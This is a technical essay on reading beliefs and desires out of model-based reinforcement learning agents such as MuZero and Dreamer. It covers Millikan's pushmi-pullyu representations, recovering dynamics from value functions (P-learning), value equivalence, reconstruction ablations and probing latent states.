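A third option is that the reward predictor both describes the world, as a belief does, and directs action, as a desire does. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that some states do both. One example is the call that a hen makes to her chicks when she finds food. The call describes because it serves its purpose only if there is food where the hen is, and it directs because its function is to bring the chicks there to eat. It leads straight to the behaviour, without the chicks having to form a belief about food, consult a desire to eat and then work out what to do.

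A reward predictor's output has a similar pair of contents. A score of 1 describes a latent state as one that yields a reward of 1 and directs the planner to bring that state about. In Millikan's theory, the function of a kind of thing is, roughly, what it has done that explains why the kind persists. An observer can find both a describing and a directing function in a reward predictor's history. Training kept the weights whose predictions matched observed rewards, and engineers kept the design because agents that plan with it perform well.

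Millikan thinks that mixed states are more primitive than beliefs and desires, and not just a belief and a desire joined together. Pure descriptions and pure goals are useful only to an animal capable of practical inference, the step from a fact and a goal to an action. MuZero's search does something like this when it combines forecasts with scores, since the same score can lead to a left or right turn depending on the forecast. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* makes a related point, that systems which search forward with a model have a form of agency that can reasonably be called acting for reasons. So although the reward predictor has two functions, a planner uses it much as Millikan thinks an animal uses a pure desire. In *Pushmi-pullyu Representations and Mindreading in Chimpanzees*, Danón separates "pure" mixed states from more complex ones that allow more flexible responses,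 and a reward predictor would fit better in the second group.

MuZero's policy output is closer to what Millikan describes, because it both predicts the search's choices and guides them. Millikan suggests that human intentions work this way. Someone's intention to leave at six makes them leave then, and they can also treat it as a fact when they plan the rest of the evening.

Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that Millikan's category is too broad. The category rests on a theory in which a state represents something only if it helps some user, such as a chick, to perform a function. Every representation therefore has a condition it should correspond to and an effect it should help produce. If that is enough for describing and directing, then all representations do both, which Millikan wants to avoid. A dynamics model's forecasts would direct as well as describe,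 and calling the reward predictor mixed would not distinguish it from any other representation.

One reply is that a state directs only if it has a tight, almost automatic connection to a response, as when a red-backed salamander smells a predator and an internal signal makes it forage less. A human perception that can inform many different decisions would then only describe. Artiga answers that, on the same theory, what a state describes depends on what the systems that use it need in order to produce their particular effects, so a state with no particular effects would not describe anything definite either. The reply also oddly implies that the reward predictor's score is pure description, even while the planner pursues whatever scores highest, because no fixed action follows from a high score.

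An observer can diagnose an agent without settling this dispute, but has to record separately how well the reward predictor's scores match the environment's rewards and which outcomes those scores lead the planner to pursue. If the reward predictor gives the wall a high score in the coin level, that score doesn't match the reward, and it leads the agent to the wrong place. Engineers would have to correct the same scores whether they called the fault a false belief or a misplaced desire.

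Even a complete reading of the reward predictor might miss some of what an agent cares about. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz gives the example of Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she keeps meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. If she had asked whether to have something spicy, she might have eaten something else. Aronowitz argues that Masha still values part of her former life, because her old values remain in the way she divides up her options.

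An agent's latent state divides up its options too. Suppose engineers train MuZero to collect coins, then replace its reward predictor with one for gems. If the latent state did not distinguish gems from the background, because gems had never affected reward, the agent would ignore them. An observer might find nothing wrong with the new reward predictor, since the old priorities would persist in what the encoder left out. Models that merge all states of equal value are an extreme case. Aronowitz's argument applies only to agents with limited computing resources, which includes every agent discussed here.

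### One value, several explanations

A value head is harder to classify than a reward predictor because even a perfectly accurate value combines several kinds of information. For a world with a finite number of states, write V for the list of values, r for the list of expected rewards in each state, and P for the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation then becomes

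V = r + γPV

Solving for V gives

V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse is equal to the infinite sum I + γP + γ²P² + …, so each of its entries is the discounted number of times the agent can expect to visit one state after starting from another. To get a value, multiply those expected visits by the rewards and add up the results. The rewards enter through r, the discount through γ, and the dynamics and the policy together through P. The value head outputs only the total.

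Suppose an agent with a discount of 0.9, which leaves the first reward undiscounted, expects to pass through three states in a row and find a coin worth 1 in the third. Its discounted expected visits to the states are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, so the starting state has a value of 0.81. A second agent with the same discount expects to find the coin in the second state but values it at only 0.9. Its starting state has a value of 0.9 × 0.9, which is also 0.81. The first agent believes that the coin is further away, and the second wants it less. Comparing the values they give the second state doesn't distinguish them either, because both values are 0.9.

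Other explanations fit the same number:

| What produces the value | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A coin worth 1 on the third step | 0.9² × 1 | 0.81 |
| A coin worth 0.9 on the second step | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.81 |
| A coin worth 1 on the second step, behind a jump that fails one time in ten | 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 | 0.81 |
| A coin worth 1 on the second step, with a policy that turns back one time in ten | 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 | 0.81 |
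| A coin worth 1 on the second step, with a discount of 0.81 | 0.81 × 1 | 0.81 |

An observer of MuZero or Dreamer can rule out some of these explanations by reading the discount from the code and inspecting the policy. That leaves the rewards and the dynamics, which correspond roughly to desire and belief. If the observer also knew the rewards, the values would provide evidence about the dynamics.

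### Solving for the dynamics

In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) developed P-learning, a method for inferring a world model from an agent's values. It keeps the values fixed and adjusts a model of the world until it fits them, which reverses Q-learning, a standard model-free method that adjusts the values to fit the world. The resulting model has dynamics under which the agent's values make sense, and Letcher and colleagues describe such a model as one possible subjective belief of the agent.

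The method works on agents that have learned to pursue several goals, each with its own reward function. For a goal g, Q(s, a, g) is the return that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Define

M(s′, g) = r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)

which is what arriving in state s′ is worth to the agent under goal g. The Bellman equation then requires each Q-value to be the average of these amounts over the possible next states:

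Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) M(s′, g)

P-learning treats Q and M as known and P as unknown. If there are finitely many states and goals, M is a matrix with a row for each goal and a column for each state, and the equation becomes MP(s, a) = Q(s, a). The method starts with a guess, P₀, and repeatedly applies the update

Pₙ₊₁(s, a) = Pₙ(s, a) − α Mᵀ [ MPₙ(s, a) − Q(s, a) ]

The expression in square brackets is the gap between the Q-values that the current guess implies and the ones the agent has. Multiplying it by Mᵀ, the transpose of M, turns the gap into a correction for the probability of each next state, and α controls the size of the correction. Letcher and colleagues prove that if α is small enough, the guesses converge to

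P∞(s, a) = M⁺Q(s, a) + (I − M⁺M)P₀(s, a)

M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, a substitute for the inverse that exists even when M has no inverse. The first term is the part of the answer that the agent's values determine. The second is what remains of the initial guess. If the goals supply enough independent equations, the second term is zero and only one set of dynamics fits the values.

One reward function may not be enough to identify what an agent believes. Suppose a jump can end on a left platform, on a right platform or in a pit. Under the first goal, these outcomes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the agent, and its Q-value for jumping is 0.5. The agent might be certain that it will land on the right platform, or it might believe that it has an even chance of landing on the left platform or in the pit, since both beliefs give the same Q-value. If P-learning started by guessing that all three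 outcomes were equally likely, that guess would also give a Q-value of 0.5, so the method would return it unchanged.

If the outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 0 under a second goal, and the agent's Q-value for jumping is 0, then the right platform has a probability of 0. The first goal's equation then gives the left platform a probability of one half, and the pit must have the other half because probabilities add up to 1. The basic update doesn't impose that condition, so it would need a third goal to reach the same answer.

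Letcher and colleagues work out how many goals are necessary. If every action has one certain result, one reward function is enough in almost all cases, because P-learning only has to find the next state whose worth matches the Q-value. This fails if two states are worth the same, as in a maze with one rewarded exit, where all cells at the same distance from the exit have the same value. If actions have uncertain results, the guarantee generally requires as many goals as there are states, but fewer if each action can lead to only a few states. If an action has N known possible next states, N − 1 suitable goals are enough.

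Extra discount factors or policies cannot always replace extra rewards. Letcher and colleagues prove that for any number of states four or more, there are worlds whose dynamics nobody could recover from a single reward function, even with the values for every policy and discount factor.

### What P-learning recovered

Letcher and colleagues tested the method on model-free agents. One test used FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells divided into four rooms. They extracted the dynamics from a trained agent's values, trained a new policy entirely inside the extracted model, and tested that policy in the real grid on two goals the agent had never pursued.

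In the first variant, moves were deterministic, and one training goal was enough to recover the dynamics exactly. To avoid ties, the researchers had subtracted a different random amount from the reward in each cell. In the second variant, wind pushed the agent off course half the time. With four goals, the new policy came within about 1% of the best possible return, although here the researchers had built into the method the fact that the agent could only stay put or move to a neighbouring cell. In the third, four cells teleported the agent to a random place in the opposite room. With twenty goals, the new policy came within about 0.1% of the best return, although the theory guarantees success only with 68.

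Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints. The agent learned to move the fingertip to four positions, and its rewards never depended directly on joint speed. Even so, a policy trained inside the extracted model was nearly optimal at reaching a target speed. The agent's beliefs about how the arm moves therefore covered much more than the four positions in its goals.

The extracted Reacher model was also much more accurate than the Q-values it came from, with a normalised error of about 0.0001 compared with about 0.6. One possible reason is that P-learning depends on how values relate from one step to the next. In a region without rewards, doubling all of an agent's values would make them badly wrong, but each Q-value would still equal the discounted value of the state that follows.

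A test on MountainCar, in which a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley, comes closest to separating belief from desire. One agent learned to reach four positions and another learned to reach four speeds. The world models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The result suggests that the agents had different desires but the same beliefs, including the same mistakes. However, the researchers used the same kind of network and settings for both extractions, so some of the shared error may come from the method.

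Letcher and colleagues also trained Reacher agents with 42 different network sizes. Agents that earned more reward had more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation is strong, but it comes from one task, and a larger network might improve both an agent's performance and its values without one causing the other.

### What a capable policy has to encode

A model-free agent can store knowledge of the dynamics in its policy as well as in its values. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must encode an accurate model of its environment in its policy. Their method for recovering that model needs only the agent's choices and the instructions it was following.

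The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, in which every state is reachable from every other and the probabilities never change. There must be at least two actions. The agent accepts instructions made up of steps, such as "reach this state, then take that action", including instructions that offer a choice between two sequences. For every instruction of up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Richens and colleagues then show how to estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

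√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose we want to know how often jumping from a certain ledge succeeds. We tell the agent to return to the ledge and jump 100 times, and to commit at the start to aiming for either at most r successes or more than r. If jumps succeed 30% of the time, an ideal agent will choose "more than r" when r is small and switch to "at most r" when r reaches about 30. The switching point shows the odds implied by the agent's policy. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but the limit on its failures also limits how far off the switching point can be.

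With P = 0.3, n = 101 and no failures, the formula limits the error to 0.065. If the agent is only half as successful as the best possible agent, the limit rises to about 0.092. For a rare event with a probability of 0.001, the error could be more than four times the probability, so a competent agent might have almost no information about an unusual way to fall into a pit. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no world model, and Richens and colleagues prove that its policy may contain no information about the transition probabilities.

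In experiments on a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, the recovered model was accurate on average even though the agents failed completely at some instructions, a kind of failure the theorem's assumptions rule out. Average error fell as the agents became able to follow longer instructions, at about the rate the formula suggests.

The theorem has limited use for diagnosing a failure. It describes how closely the recovered model matches the real world, so it applies to agents that are right about the world, whereas an observer of a failed agent wants to find out what it got wrong. Richens and colleagues point out that we could recover the agent's own model if we instead assumed that the agent acts almost optimally given its beliefs, true or not. But this assumes that the agent has such beliefs and acts on them. They also say that the theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model,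 not that the agent uses it to plan. MuZero and Dreamer, in their usual form, learn from one reward function and take no instructions, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly.

### Beliefs in the value head

These results mean that an observer cannot treat a value head's outputs as representing desires alone. The outputs also depend on expectations about what will happen next, and in a model-based agent these may differ from the expectations in the dynamics model.

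Suppose MuZero's dynamics model predicts that a jump from a ledge always succeeds, but in real games it fails half the time. Landing is worth 1, falling is worth 0, and the discount is 0.9. According to the dynamics model, the ledge should have a value of 0.9. But the value head learns partly from rewards received in real games, so it may have learned a value of 0.45. An observer who read only the dynamics model would conclude that the agent considers the jump safe, and would miss the evidence in the value head that it isn't. DreamerV3's critic learns mostly from imagined episodes, so its values can diverge less from its dynamics model's predictions.

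P-learning could in principle expose such a conflict by extracting the dynamics implied by the value head and comparing them with the explicit model. It would first need adapting because it requires Q-values, which depend on an action as well as a state, and the value heads of MuZero and DreamerV3 estimate the value of a state alone. MuZero's search does produce Q-values, but it calculates them with the dynamics model, so inverting them would partly recover that same model. TD-MPC2 is a better candidate because its value head takes an action as an input. Letcher and colleagues also leave out environments that the agent can only partly observe, which include many of the tasks Dreamer was designed for.

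The greater difficulty is that P-learning requires the reward functions as input. Imagine an agent whose values rise towards the end wall wherever the coin is. If we supply a reward for getting the coin, P-learning will search for dynamics that make those values correct, and the result may be that the agent falsely believes a last step to the right leads to the coin. If we supply a reward for reaching the wall, ordinary dynamics can explain the same values, and the result is that the agent has an unintended desire. The method therefore doesn't resolve the original puzzle about the coin.

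This problem did not arise in the experiments because Letcher and colleagues chose the rewards themselves and the agents learned to pursue them. With a model-based agent, an observer could try using the reward predictor's output as the known reward. But a value head trained on actual rewards may be inconsistent with the reward predictor as well as with the dynamics model, and P-learning would treat both inconsistencies as beliefs about the environment's dynamics.

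## World models that keep only what matters for value

A dynamics model can be wrong about the world and still support perfect plans, as long as it gets the values right. A loss like MuZero's does little to correct the model's other mistakes. An observer who searches such a model for beliefs may therefore find gaps and false predictions unrelated to why the agent failed. Agents that learn to reconstruct what they see, as Dreamer does, have fewer gaps of this kind but still have gaps of other kinds.

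### Value equivalence

Suppose a jump is equally likely to land the agent on a low platform or a high one. Under the agent's policy, the low platform is worth 0 and the high one is worth 1, so the expected value after jumping is 0.5. A model that predicts the agent will always land on a middle ledge worth 0.5 gets the jump's value right, even though it is wrong about where the agent will land.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, define this kind of agreement with the Bellman operator. The operator takes a policy π and a function v that gives each state a number, and it returns an updated number for each state:

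T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

Here the policy supplies the action a, and the environment supplies the reward and the next state s′. If a learned model supplies them instead, the result is T̃_π v(s). The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions F, if

T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in F

The model with the middle ledge passes this test if F contains only the function above. It fails if F also contains a function that is 1 on the ledge and 0 on both platforms, because that function averages 0 over the real outcomes and 1 over the model's. Adding a policy or function can rule out more models. Once F contains all functions, only a perfect copy of the environment passes, and an agent with limited capacity may be unable to learn one.

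Proper value equivalence is a looser requirement, which uses only the value functions of the policies themselves:

ṽ_π = v_π for every π in Π

The function v_π gives the true values of policy π, and ṽ_π gives the values π would have if the model were the environment. Even when Π contains every policy, several models can meet this condition. Grimm and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal in one of these models is also optimal in the environment. This still holds if Π contains only the deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. It can fail if Π omits even one deterministic policy, since that policy may be the only optimal one.

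A properly value-equivalent model can ignore anything that never affects value. If a state includes the pattern on the wallpaper, the model can predict that the pattern changes at random without making its plans worse. It can also be wrong about movement. Grimm and colleagues picked one such model of a FourRooms grid at random and compared the best policy's paths in the model and in the real grid. The model's paths contained many diagonal moves, which the grid does not allow. The errors balance out, so every policy still has the right value.

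The prediction of a diagonal move is a false belief under the working definition. Correcting it would not improve the agent's plans, however, because the best policy in the model is already the best policy in the grid. An observer who finds a false prediction inside a failed agent therefore still has to show that it affected the agent's values or choices.

### What MuZero's loss guarantees

MuZero's designers did not set out to satisfy these definitions, but Grimm and colleagues show that a simplified version of its loss limits how far the model can be from proper value equivalence. The simplified version leaves out the policy loss and squares every mismatch:

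ℓ = Σₖ [ (yₜ₊ₖ − vᵏ)² + (uₜ₊ₖ − rᵏ)² ]

As before, y is the value target, u is the real reward, and vᵏ and rᵏ are the predictions k steps into a latent rollout. The result is

C · E[ℓ] ≥ ‖ v_π − (T̃_π)ᴷ v_π ‖²

where C is a positive constant and π is the policy that produced the training games. To compute the right-hand side, start with the true values of π, apply the model's Bellman operator K times, and measure how far the result is from the true values. If the distance is 0, the model is properly value equivalent for π.

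The proof splits this distance into the value head's own error, the model's error in predicting value K steps ahead, and its errors in predicting rewards along the way, all of which the loss penalises. The proof also assumes that the value head's worst error in any state is at most a fixed multiple of its typical error in the states that the agent visits. If a value head were accurate in the training levels and badly wrong in unfamiliar ones, that multiple would have to be very large, and the bound would be too loose to be of much use.

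The bound also covers only one policy. The guarantee about optimal planning requires covering every deterministic policy, so it does not apply to MuZero. A model might give the right values for the agent's usual policy but the wrong values for others, and He and colleagues found that MuZero is less accurate on unfamiliar policies. Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by saving past versions of the policy and training the model to get their values right too. This gave a small but significant improvement in the median score across 57 Atari games.

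### Two rooms with one latent state

Suppose an agent starts each episode in either a red room or a blue room. In both rooms, stepping forward earns a coin worth 1, any other action earns nothing, and the episode ends after one action. MuZero's targets for reward, value and policy are then the same in both rooms, so the representation function can map both images to the same latent state without raising the loss.

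Proper value equivalence compares models over a fixed set of states. A related idea, bisimulation, determines which states can be merged. It groups states that have the same immediate rewards and lead to the same groups, so the red and blue rooms belong together. An agent that merges them can follow only policies that treat the rooms alike, and the merged model's values are exactly right for those policies.

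Suppose a probe trained to identify the agent's room from the latent state does no better than chance. The agent may have failed to learn the difference between the rooms, perhaps because its encoder could not pick up the colour, or it may have had no use for the difference. Chance accuracy is consistent with both explanations. The latent state may also contain the colour in a form that the probe cannot read. Vakalis (2026) makes this point about probes in general in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, arguing that a failed reading is a fact about the particular probe and does not prove that the information is absent.

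Retraining can help separate these cases. In one of Vakalis's environments, a hidden coefficient governed how a signal changed from one moment to the next. When a network was trained only to predict the next token, probes could not recover the coefficient from any of the states they tested. Vakalis estimated that tracking it would have reduced the loss by only about 0.3%. When the same kind of network, trained on the same data for the same number of steps, also had to predict the coefficient directly, the probe could recover it. The first network's data therefore contained enough information to learn the coefficient, but its training objective provided little reward for doing so. An engineer could run the same check on the two rooms by retraining the agent with an extra output that identifies the room.

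Like the latent state that left out gems, the merged state becomes a problem if the rewards change. Suppose engineers decide to reward only the coin in the red room, and they retrain the reward predictor but not the encoder. The predictor receives the same latent state in both rooms, so it must make the same prediction for both. If the rooms are equally common, the prediction with the lowest squared error is 0.5. No setting of the reward predictor or the value head can represent a preference for the red coin. The agent would keep collecting the blue coin, and an observer might mistake this for a persistent desire for it.

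A world model keeps more information about its environment when it is trained on several different targets. Vakalis trained a world model in the style of DreamerV3 on images that depended on four slowly changing quantities and contained a distractor that dominated reconstruction. A linear probe explained 10% of the variation in the four quantities when the model had to predict one number computed from them, and 76.5% when it had to predict all four. The probe could recover as many independent directions as there were independent targets, from one to four. The same pattern appeared when the targets went through the model's value head.

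Vakalis limits this result to targets that are simple weighted sums. A single reward that depends on the quantities in a more complex way might preserve more than one of them. Still, the result suggests why an agent with one reward function is a poor place to look for a full set of beliefs. Letcher and colleagues' P-learning has a similar limit when it works backwards from values, and more goals help there too.

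Some engineers now use this freedom on purpose. *VPFlow* (2026), a method for reaching goals from recorded data, treats two latent states as equivalent for a goal if its value function rates them equally. The dynamics model only has to predict some state with the right value. An observer reading that prediction would therefore learn only how valuable the expected state is for the goal, not which state the agent expects to reach.

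### When a false model has the lower loss

In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove that value-aware losses, as engineers normally use them, can give a false model a lower loss than the correct one, not just an equal one. Training therefore does not always recover the correct model and value function. This happens with stochastic models, which draw the next state at random from a predicted distribution. The loss is the squared difference between the value of the state the model drew and the value of the state that really followed.

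For the jump, a true model draws the low and high platforms with equal odds. Its draw is independent of the real outcome, so the two disagree half the time. Each disagreement gives a squared error of 1, so the expected squared error is 0.5. The false model that always predicts the middle ledge is off by 0.5 every time, so its squared error is 0.25.

The derivation in the paper explains these figures. The expected loss is the sum of three terms:

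(model's mean value − true mean value)² + variance of the model's values + variance of the real values

Only the first term measures what the engineer cares about. The middle term penalises a model for being uncertain, even when the world is random, and the last term is the same for every model. The sum is 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for the true model and 0 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 for the false one.

In this example, a false model beats a true one but still gives the right value, because the middle ledge is worth exactly the true average. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that no state is worth exactly the average. If the ledge is worth 0.6 instead, the model that always predicts the ledge has an error of 0.01 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.26. It still beats the true model, but now it overestimates the value of jumping.

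Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by subtracting the middle term. They can estimate this term because the model, unlike the real world, can be sampled from the same state as many times as needed. If the loss averages the values of k samples, the middle term is the model's variance divided by k, and the correction subtracts that amount.

| Model of the jump | Expected value | Usual loss | Corrected loss |
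|---|---|---|---|
| True model: low or high platform at equal odds | 0.5 (right) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Always a ledge worth 0.5 | 0.5 (right) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always a ledge worth 0.6 | 0.6 (wrong) | 0.26 | 0.26 |

After the correction, the true model beats the one that gets the value wrong, but it only ties with the model that predicts a ledge worth 0.5. The correction therefore fixes the value errors but doesn't determine the dynamics, so an observer could still find a model that predicts the agent will land somewhere it never does.

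Even with a perfect stochastic model, the value head has a separate problem. MuZero's loss trains the value of an imagined state on the rewards that followed a real one. If the model samples the low platform while the agent really lands on the high one, the loss pushes the value of the low platform towards 1. Over many jumps, the targets for both platforms average 0.5, so a value head trained only this way would rate them equally, and an observer might conclude that the agent had no preference between them. Voelcker and colleagues recommend using their corrected loss for the model and a standard value-learning loss for the value head.

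In tests on small random worlds with 50 states, the corrected loss reliably gave the most accurate values, except in deterministic worlds. Correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved the performance of agents trained to control a simulated humanoid, but it made less difference for a simulated dog.

The original MuZero and TD-MPC2 avoid both problems because their dynamics models are deterministic, so their predictions have no variance to penalise. Voelcker and colleagues also prove that a deterministic model can be enough to get one-step values right in a random world. If states and values vary continuously, there is always a state whose value equals the average over the possible next states, and the model can predict that state. An observer who took this prediction literally would think the agent was certain of landing on the middle ledge, but the model can predict only one state and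 predicts that ledge because it gives the right value.

### What Dreamer learns from images and from rewards

Dreamer's decoder can reconstruct the image of the room more accurately if the latent state records whether the walls are red or blue. Reconstruction therefore favours latent states that distinguish the rooms, even though their coins are equally good. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes why this is a drawback from the point of view of value-aware learning: reconstruction penalises a model for errors in details unrelated to reward, and complex images contain many such details.

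In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues tested how much DreamerV2 depended on image reconstruction and reward prediction. They trained it on 55 Atari games and blocked the gradient of either one before it reached the latent state. The image decoder or reward predictor could still learn to read the latent state but could no longer change it. They counted scores within 5% of each other as ties.

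| Version of DreamerV2 | Games better | Games tied | Games worse | Median score (professional gamer = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All gradients | – | – | – | 1.64 |
| Image gradients blocked | 3 | 1 | 51 | 0.04 |
| Reward gradients blocked | 15 | 18 | 22 | 1.68 |

DreamerV2 could barely play without the image gradients. Removing the reward gradients hardly changed its median score and improved its performance in 15 games. Hafner and colleagues suggest that a representation not specific to past rewards may generalise better to new situations.

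In DreamerV2, training the actor and critic does not alter the latent state either. The version with blocked reward gradients therefore had a latent state that no reward or value loss had shaped, and it still supported good play. This is about as close as a Dreamer agent comes to keeping its beliefs in a separate component. Rewards still had an indirect influence, because the agent's own play supplied the training images. An agent that never visited a room because it offered no reward would have had few images of it to learn from.

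The failure without image gradients means that DreamerV2's reward signal was too weak to train a good latent state on its own. Rewards can still do so in other agents, since MuZero plays Atari well without reconstructing anything.

Hafner and colleagues ran a matching test with DreamerV3 on 14 tasks from several kinds of environment. They blocked either the reconstruction gradients or the gradients of both reward and value prediction. Again, performance depended mostly on reconstruction. They see this as a reason to try pretraining world models on data without rewards.

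### Dreamer without reconstruction

*MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) removes reconstruction from Dreamer and instead trains the latent state to predict rewards, values and whether the episode continues, much as MuZero does. It adds a part that predicts which action caused the change from one moment to the next. It also trains a decoder whose gradient stops before the latent state, so the decoder can show what the state contains without influencing it.

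On 20 simulated control tasks, MuDreamer's mean score was 785, compared with 740 for DreamerV3. Without the value and action predictors, MuDreamer's mean score fell to 505. Its decoder reconstructed the scenes accurately, although no loss had trained the latent state to support reconstruction. A model can therefore retain far more information than its losses explicitly train it to keep, at least when the simulated body's position matters to both value and action.

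The two agents differed much more when the researchers replaced the plain backgrounds with videos of driving cars. MuDreamer scored 517 and DreamerV3 scored 84, compared with 48 for random actions. DreamerV3's pictures showed details of the background but lost the agent's own body, while MuDreamer's showed the body against a blurred or plain background. MuDreamer had dropped part of the scene but kept more of the information it needed. The absence of cars from its latent state would therefore be a sensible omission, whereas the missing body helps explain why DreamerV3 failed.

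MuDreamer did less well in Crafter, a lightweight game modelled on Minecraft whose score gives extra weight to rare achievements. Hauri and Zenke (2026) report in *Dreamer-CDP* that it scored 7.3%, compared with 14.5% for DreamerV3. They suggest that actions are a weak training signal in this game. Their variant turns each observation into a vector and trains the memory to predict the next observation's vector. It scored 16.2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from DreamerV3's score, though it collected somewhat less total reward.

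Hauri and Zenke then removed parts of their agent. With neither reconstruction nor the new prediction loss, the score dropped to 3.2%. With the new loss in place but the reward gradients blocked, it was 12.7%. So the agent kept most of its performance in Crafter without pixel reconstruction or reward gradients shaping the latent state. This is useful for anyone who wants a world model free of reward, but it makes the latent state harder to inspect. The target vectors come from a part of the network that is also learning, and nothing requires them to preserve any particular fact about the scene. The researchers had to train a separate decoder to see what the latent state holds.

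### How far a reconstruction shows beliefs

An observer has more reason to expect visible facts in the latent state when the model is trained to reconstruct its observations. If a probe finds no trace of the room's colour in MuZero, the agent may not have needed it. In a Dreamer agent, the colour would have improved every frame the decoder produced, so its absence is better evidence that something went wrong. The observer can also decode Dreamer's latent rollouts to see, for example, whether the model predicts that a jump will end on a platform or in a pit.

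Reconstruction favors objects that take up more of the image, but size may be a poor guide to importance. DreamerV2 did worse than simpler agents at Video Pinball, where the ball is a single pixel. Hafner and colleagues suspect that the reconstruction loss did not encourage the latent state to represent the ball, which made up about 0.02% of each 64-by-64-pixel image. A model could leave it out and still reconstruct the rest of the table almost perfectly.

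Some facts do not appear in any single frame. Vakalis gives the example of friction, which an agent can infer only from how things move over time. Training a decoder to reconstruct each frame does little directly to make the latent state store friction. Vakalis also points out that even when the latent state contains the right fact now, the dynamics model may update it wrongly at the next step. An accurate reconstruction of the present is therefore weak evidence about what the agent expects to happen.

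Kim (2026) argues in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* that a latent state can be good enough for predicting observations without preserving the distinctions that matter for reward or action, so an accurate forecast may not help the agent choose well. Conversely, a state that supports good choices may leave out most of the scene. A decoded picture that shows a moved coin, like a successful probe, doesn't establish whether the actor used that information. A picture without the coin would be harder to interpret, because the latent state might have recorded the coin's position even if the decoder failed to draw something so small.

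## Probing the dynamics model for what the agent believes

Suppose an agent has just run past a coin, and an observer wants to know whether it registered the coin and what it expected to happen if it turned back. The observer can decode the latent state into a picture, train a probe to recover one fact from it, compare the agent's predictions with what it later encodes, or change the latent state and see whether the predictions change to match. These methods are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. Pictures and probes can show that the latent state contains a fact. The comparison tests whether the dynamics model preserves or updates that fact correctly in its predictions, and the intervention tests whether anything in the agent depends on it.

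### Decoding latent states into pictures

MuZero has no decoder, so researchers who want pictures from it have to add one. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) did this for agents trained on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The decoder's reconstruction loss also shaped the latent state. For the Atari games, they added a consistency loss, which aligns the latent states that the dynamics model predicts with the ones that the encoder later produces. Plain MuZero has neither loss, so these agents differ from it.

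The decoder made no consistent difference to play. Agents with it were slightly stronger than agents without it in both board games, but they scored lower in Breakout (359 against 383) and higher in Ms. Pacman (4,529 against 3,733). Two agents can play equally well with different latent states, though, so the decoded pictures are better evidence of what MuZero can learn to represent than of what a standard MuZero represents.

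The decoded Go and Gomoku boards were accurate for positions like those at the end of training. The Atari pictures had the right outlines, but the ball was sometimes missing in Breakout and the ghosts were blurred in Ms. Pacman. An agent that scores 359 in Breakout is almost certainly responding to the ball, so the ball's absence from the picture is weak evidence that the agent has lost track of it.

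The decoder's pictures were worse for situations from the start of training, which no longer came up in the final network's own games. Stones blurred, and bricks, ghosts and balls disappeared. This makes failures in new situations harder to diagnose, because the decoder is least reliable there.

How much an observer can learn from the decoded pictures also depends on how strongly the network was trained to produce them. In Breakout, Guei and colleagues varied the weight of the decoder loss and switched the consistency loss on and off. The pictures were mostly wrong at decoder weights of 15 or less and much better at 25 or more. The agents' scores stayed between 331 and 384 across these settings, with no clear trend.

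### Probes for particular facts

A probe gives a number in place of a judgement by eye. Researchers freeze the network, record its latent states together with a known quantity such as the ball's position, train the probe on some of the recordings and test it on the rest. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the numbers in the latent state, while a nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network. The standard score is

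R² = 1 − Σ (true − predicted)² / Σ (true − mean)²

A score of 1 means the probe predicts perfectly, 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score means it does worse than that.

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two world models trained on Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each image into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. DIAMOND generates the next image by diffusion, which starts from noise and removes it in steps. The table gives the R² for the best layer of each model in Breakout and for a control probe that read the raw pixels.

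| Fact | Raw pixels | IRIS, linear | IRIS, nonlinear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are the least informative, because the probe did just as well on the raw screen. The ball is a better test because the probe could not find it in the pixels, which means the models must have transformed the input to make it readable. In Pong, which has no bricks, linear probes recovered the ball's position with an R² of at least 0.95 in both models.

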